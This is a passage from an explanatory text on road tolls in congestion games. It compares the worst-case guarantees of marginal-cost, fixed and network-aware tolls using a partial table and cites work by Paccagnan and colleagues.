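| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 57.4 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 268 | 391 | 89.4 | 55.5 |

The marginal-cost toll has a worse guarantee than no toll in every row. The best fixed tolls do almost as well as the best varying ones when prices don't rise too steeply, and they are simple to apply. For example, if a road's price is a quadratic function of its load, the best fixed toll is three times the coefficient of the squared term. Tolls that use information about the whole network improve the guarantee only slightly, to 2 in the first row and 52 in the last.

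These are worst cases over all networks, and the worst network changes as the number of users grows. Paccagnan and colleagues describe earlier work that found that, on any fixed network, marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of users increases.
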